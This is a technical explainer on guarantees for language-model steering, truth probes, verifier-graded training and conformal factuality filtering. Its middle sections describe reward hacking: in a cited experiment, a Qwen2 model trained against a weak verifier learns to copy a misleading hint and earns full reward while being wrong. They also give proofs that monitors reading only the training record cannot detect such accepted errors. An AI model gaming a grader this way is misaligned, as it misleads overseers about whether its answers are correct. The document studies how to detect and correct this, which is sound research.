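Some controls provably keep an activation within a chosen region. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) proves this for a method that makes the smallest change needed to bring a probe's score within set limits. The proof covers only the score, not whether the resulting text is true. A guarantee about truth requires outside information on which answers are correct, and it holds only under conditions that are easy to violate.

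### A guarantee about the probe's score

LiSeCo, short for Linear Semantic Control, uses a probe at each layer to predict some attribute of the text, such as the probability that it is toxic. If x is the activation and w is the probe's weights, the prediction is ν(w·x). Here ν is a function that always rises with its input, usually the S-shaped sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. The user chooses a lower limit a and an upper limit b, and the method finds the push θ that solves

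minimise ‖θ‖² subject to a ≤ ν(w·(x + θ)) ≤ b

The solution is MERA's correction for predicted error with a second limit added. If the prediction is too high, the push has to lower w·x to ν⁻¹(b), the value at which the prediction equals b. Any part of the push perpendicular to w would add length without changing the prediction, so the shortest push lies along w:

θ = ((ν⁻¹(b) − w·x) / ‖w‖²) w

If the prediction is too low, a replaces b.

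For example, let w be (3, 4) and the upper limit 0.12, which the sigmoid gives for an input of about −2. The activation (2, 0.5) has w·x = 8, so the probe gives a probability of nearly 1 that the text is toxic. The push is (−10/25) × (3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6), and the new activation (0.8, −1.1) has w·x = −2, which is at the limit.

The proof requires little more than a linear probe and limits that the probe's score can reach. The probe doesn't have to be accurate, so the guarantee would hold even if the probe's weights were random. Each push is the smallest possible only for its own layer, because finding the best set of pushes for all layers together would be too slow.

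Cheng and Amo Alonso also state that for the guarantee to apply to the finished text, the probe's prediction at every possible activation would have to equal the score that text gets after the remaining layers have run. They accept that this rarely holds in practice.

In their experiments on three models, the steered activations scored within the chosen limits every time. The text followed less exactly. Lower limits made it less toxic and less negative, but even extreme limits didn't eliminate either trait. Steering from English to Spanish worked best, and the table shows the average probability, according to a separate classifier, that the output was Spanish:

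| Prompts | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the probe's training data | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Poems | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Computer code | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese instead. Its probe had learned only to tell English from Spanish, so French text could presumably satisfy it.

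Another kind of guarantee applies to groups of activations. Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii (2024), in *Steering*, describe a method by Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues that finds the smallest change that gives texts with an unwanted trait the same average activation as texts without it. No linear probe can then separate the two groups. A stronger version also matches how the activations vary. Suppose unwanted activations have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 along some direction, and wanted ones have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting 3 from each unwanted activation matches the means, while mapping each unwanted activation h to 1 + (h − 4)/2 matches the standard deviations too. But the method changes only texts that have the unwanted trait, so using it on falsehood would require knowing beforehand which statements were false.

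### Errors that a grader accepts

Training with an automatic grader has a similar gap between what the grader measures and what is true. Moya and colleagues study verifiers, their term for graders that accept or reject each answer. An accepted error is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, such as a program that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so its only mistakes are accepted errors.

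The reward can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose the verifier rejects only wrong answers. If it accepts 60% of answers and 30% of those are wrong, 42% of all answers are correct. If training raises acceptance to 90% but doubles the error rate among accepted answers to 60%, only 36% of all answers are correct.

Accepted errors influence training in proportion to how common they are, so they can reinforce themselves. In one simulation, the verifier accepted two thirds of answers at the start. When 10% of the accepted answers were errors, accuracy rose throughout training. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell throughout.

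### Why the training record can't reveal them

Suppose a model can give three answers to a question, and the verifier accepts A and B. The table lists three possible assignments of correctness, all of which fit the verifier's decisions:

| Answer | Verifier | Assignment 1 | Assignment 2 | Assignment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | accepts | correct | correct | wrong |
| B | accepts | correct | wrong | correct |
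| C | rejects | wrong | wrong | wrong |

If we do one training run under each assignment, starting from the same model and using the same random choices, every run produces the same first answer. The verifier gives that answer the same reward in each run, because its decisions don't depend on which assignment is right. Training then changes the weights in the same way, so the second answer is also the same, and so on at every step. The complete records therefore match, including the weights, the probabilities and anything computed from them.

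Moya and colleagues draw three conclusions from this:

- No monitor that uses only the record can reliably detect accepted errors. It behaves identically under assignment 1, which has none, and assignment 2, which has one. If the monitor makes random choices, its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.
- No monitor can reliably identify the errors, even if it knows that some exist. Any verdict on answer A is wrong under either assignment 2 or assignment 3, so the monitor's error rate is at least 50% under one of them.
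- No controller can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Under assignment 2 it would have to make B less likely without making A less likely, and under assignment 3 it would have to do the opposite. The controller makes the same change in both cases, so it must fail in at least one.

More data from the same verifier doesn't help, because the records stay identical however long they get. The argument also covers KL penalties, which limit how much the error rate can change but can't ensure that it falls.

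In another simulation, the researchers tested the penalty that Ackermann and colleagues propose in place of a KL penalty. They measured how often training reduced errors without losing correct answers under two opposite assignments, and found that changing the penalty's strength changed which assignment benefited. With no penalty, training achieved this at every recorded moment under the first assignment and never under the second. With the strongest penalty, it never achieved this under the first and did so less than a quarter of the time under the second.

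These results rule out a guarantee that holds under every possible assignment. A monitor can still work well on a particular task, and knowledge about the task can exclude some assignments. For example, someone who knows that B merely copies a misleading hint can exclude assignment 3.

### What audits change

An audit reveals whether a particular accepted answer is correct. In the example, an audit that finds B wrong leaves only assignment 2.

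Moya and colleagues use gradients to bring audits into training. The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest. Let g be the gradient of the acceptance rate and h the gradient of the rate of accepted errors. Audits can provide an estimate of h. Subtracting a multiple of h from each training step makes accepted errors rarer, but it can also make correct answers rarer, because both depend on the same weights.

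They therefore first remove the part of h along g. The remainder has no immediate effect on acceptance, so any reduction in errors it causes comes with an equal increase in correct answers.

Suppose there are only two weights, g is (3, 0) and h is (1, 1). The gradient of the rate of correct answers is then g − h, or (2, −1). Removing the part of h along g leaves (0, 1). With a correction strength of 7, the rates of change, in arbitrary units, are:

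| Training step | Correct answers | Accepted errors | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's reward only: (3, 0) | +6 | +3 | +9 |
| Minus 7 × (1, 1) | −1 | −11 | −12 |
| Minus 7 × (0, 1) | +13 | −4 | +9 |

The proof that this works requires the audits to cover every accepted error the model might make and the correction to outweigh the verifier's pressure toward errors. In the example, errors would still increase by 1 at a strength of 2. If h pointed exactly along g, there would be nothing left to subtract, and the method would have no effect.

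If the correction stays effective throughout training, the share q of errors among accepted answers obeys

q(t) ≤ e^(−rt) q(0) + (D/4r)(1 − e^(−rt))

where t is time, r measures how strongly the correction works, and D is an upper limit on the verifier's pressure toward errors. If r is 2 and D is 0.4, the bound falls from the starting share toward 5%. The proof also assumes accurate audits and exact gradients. If the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, the total number of correct answers could fall even as accepted errors become rarer.

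Auditing a random sample of accepted answers can be enough to estimate h. If each accepted answer has a one in four chance of being audited, counting each error found as four gives an estimate that is right on average, though noisier than one from auditing them all.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code, but the verifier checked only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the full reward. The table shows the results on test prompts after 20 rounds of training:

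| Training | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier's reward only | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| All accepted answers audited, h subtracted | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| All accepted answers audited, part of h along g removed | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| A quarter audited, h subtracted | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| A quarter audited, part of h along g removed | 95.2% | 4.4% |

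Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took about 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for all of them, and kept nearly all of the benefit. Removing the part of h along g helped the model improve sooner but didn't make it more accurate in the end. The experiment used a small model and a task where a program can check every answer, so audits took almost no effort. The reported comparisons leave out the simplest use of audits, withholding the reward from answers found to be wrong.

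### How far a truth direction reaches

Moya and colleagues don't discuss steering, so applying their argument to it is an inference. Activations can be computed from the weights and the prompts, so they are already part of the record in the proof. Reading them can't provide the missing guarantee unless the probe adds information about correctness, which contrast-consistent search doesn't do because it uses no labels.

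A direction built from true and false examples contains information about truth because someone checked the examples, but the labels cover only those examples. Suppose two assignments of truth values agree on every statement about cities and disagree on every statement about medicine. A direction learned from the city statements is the same under both assignments, so the labels alone can't prove that it separates true from false medical statements.

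A defender of truth probes could reply that one of those assignments is far-fetched, because the model learned from text about the real world and may well represent truth the same way for cities and medicine. This hypothesis is reasonable, but tests of it give mixed results.

In some experiments, probes transferred very well. *Rift* describes a probe trained on honest answers and lies about 12 facts from one subject. It perfectly separated honest answers from lies on the three other subjects tested (geography, science and history), though the samples were tiny. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements did better on MMLU questions than probes trained on MMLU itself.

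In other tests, probes clearly failed to transfer. According to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes transferred between sets of factual recall questions but generally not between different tasks, and the directions for most pairs of tasks had a cosine similarity below 0.5. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports probes for Llama 3.3 70B that were near-perfect within each kind of data. But a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, well below chance. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them.

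A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onward, but up to layer 10 they ranked nearly every negated statement the wrong way round. Testing only on affirmative statements would have missed this problem, which disappeared in the middle layers.

The choice of labels can also improve transfer. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, suspected that probes rely on superficial signs of a correct answer, such as its length. They added the word "True" or "False" after each model answer and trained a probe to tell whether the word correctly described the answer. Correct and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so an answer's length did not help the probe predict whether the word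 was right.

They trained this probe and an ordinary one on TriviaQA and tested both on two other sets of questions. The results for Gemma 2 2B, as AUROC, were:

| Test questions | Ordinary labels | "True"/"False" labels |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| HaluEval | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The ordinary probe looked slightly better on familiar questions but was clearly worse on new ones. The new labels helped in five of six such comparisons across three models. The two probes also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Small neural networks mostly transferred better than linear probes, which suggests that a single direction misses some of the signal.

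### Counting the errors that get through

A probe's error rates determine how many false answers it misses. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are false, and a probe flags 80% of the false answers and 10% of the true ones. It flags 240 false answers and 70 true ones. Of the 690 answers left unflagged, 60 (8.7%) are false.

On new topics, the probe may catch fewer errors or the model may make more of them:

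| Situation | Unflagged answers | False among them | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar topics: 300 false, 80% caught | 690 | 60 | 8.7% |
| New topics: 300 false, 50% caught | 780 | 150 | 19.2% |
| Harder topics: 600 false, 80% caught | 480 | 120 | 25.0% |

In each case the probe flags 10% of the true answers. The harder topics give the worst result even though the probe works as well as before. You can't always tell what has changed from the number of flags alone. On the new topics, for example, the flags drop from 310 to 220, which could also mean that the model had become more accurate.

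Steering the flagged answers doesn't by itself make them true. If steering corrected a quarter of the 240 flagged false answers and made a fifth of the 70 flagged true ones false, it would remove 60 errors and add 14, reducing the total from 300 to 254. If the steered model instead declined to answer, it would withhold all 240 false answers and all 70 true ones.

The probe can't measure this improvement. LiSeCo's proof guarantees that all 310 flagged activations would move into the region the probe marks as true, so the probe would flag nothing even if all 300 false answers remained.

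### Guarantees on the claims themselves

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can give a guarantee about the text a model writes. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split a model's answer into separate claims, score how reliable each one seems, and delete those that score below a threshold. They set the threshold using questions for which people have checked every claim in the model's answer.

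For each of these calibration questions, they find the lowest safe threshold, at or above which only correct claims remain. Suppose there are nine questions, with these thresholds in ascending order:

0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.63, 0.90

If a new question comes from the same source, its safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions before, between and after these nine. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth, 0.63. Deleting every claim that scores below 0.63 leaves an answer with no false claims at least 80% of the time. In general, with n calibration questions and an accepted failure rate of α, the threshold to use is at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, in the list.

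Even random scores would give the same guarantee, but the threshold would be so high that little text would remain. A truth probe could supply the scores. If the probe were poor, more claims would be lost, but the guarantee would still hold.

Deleting around half of the claims in GPT-4's short biographies raised the share with no false claims from about 25% to 80%. The method chose which claims to delete using scores based on how often GPT-4 repeated a claim across several attempts. In a biography of the journalist Michael Valpy, it deleted his date and place of birth but kept his newspaper career. In answers to questions from Google users, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share with no false claims by about 15 percentage points.

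The guarantee requires the new questions to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning their order carries no information. So a guarantee for a threshold set on biographies does not carry over to medical advice. MERA's guarantee of better average accuracy depends on the same kind of condition.

The guarantee also holds only on average. An overall rate of 80% could come from 95% on famous people and 65% on obscure ones, if the two are equally common. The guarantee also depends on the reference used to judge correctness. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), a claim counts as correct if the reference facts imply it. If the people who checked the calibration claims used a source that listed Sydney as the capital of Australia, the filter could meet its target and still let that mistake through.

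Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on models that answer from supplied documents. The guarantee failed when the questions differed from the calibration data or when the experimenters added distracting material. When the factuality target was high, many answers were empty, and an empty answer counts as factual. Chen and colleagues also note that the filter can remove false claims but can't correct them.

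*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) relaxes the condition about the source of the questions by allowing the mix of question types to change. It uses a classifier to estimate which type a new question belongs to. One of its guarantees depends on that classifier giving reliable probabilities across many groups of questions, which may be easier to meet than the original condition.

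Conformal filtering works with any model, including a steered one. If a developer calibrated the filter on the steered model's own answers, the guarantee would apply to steering and filtering together. If the developer later changed the steering direction or strength, they would need to check a new set of answers.
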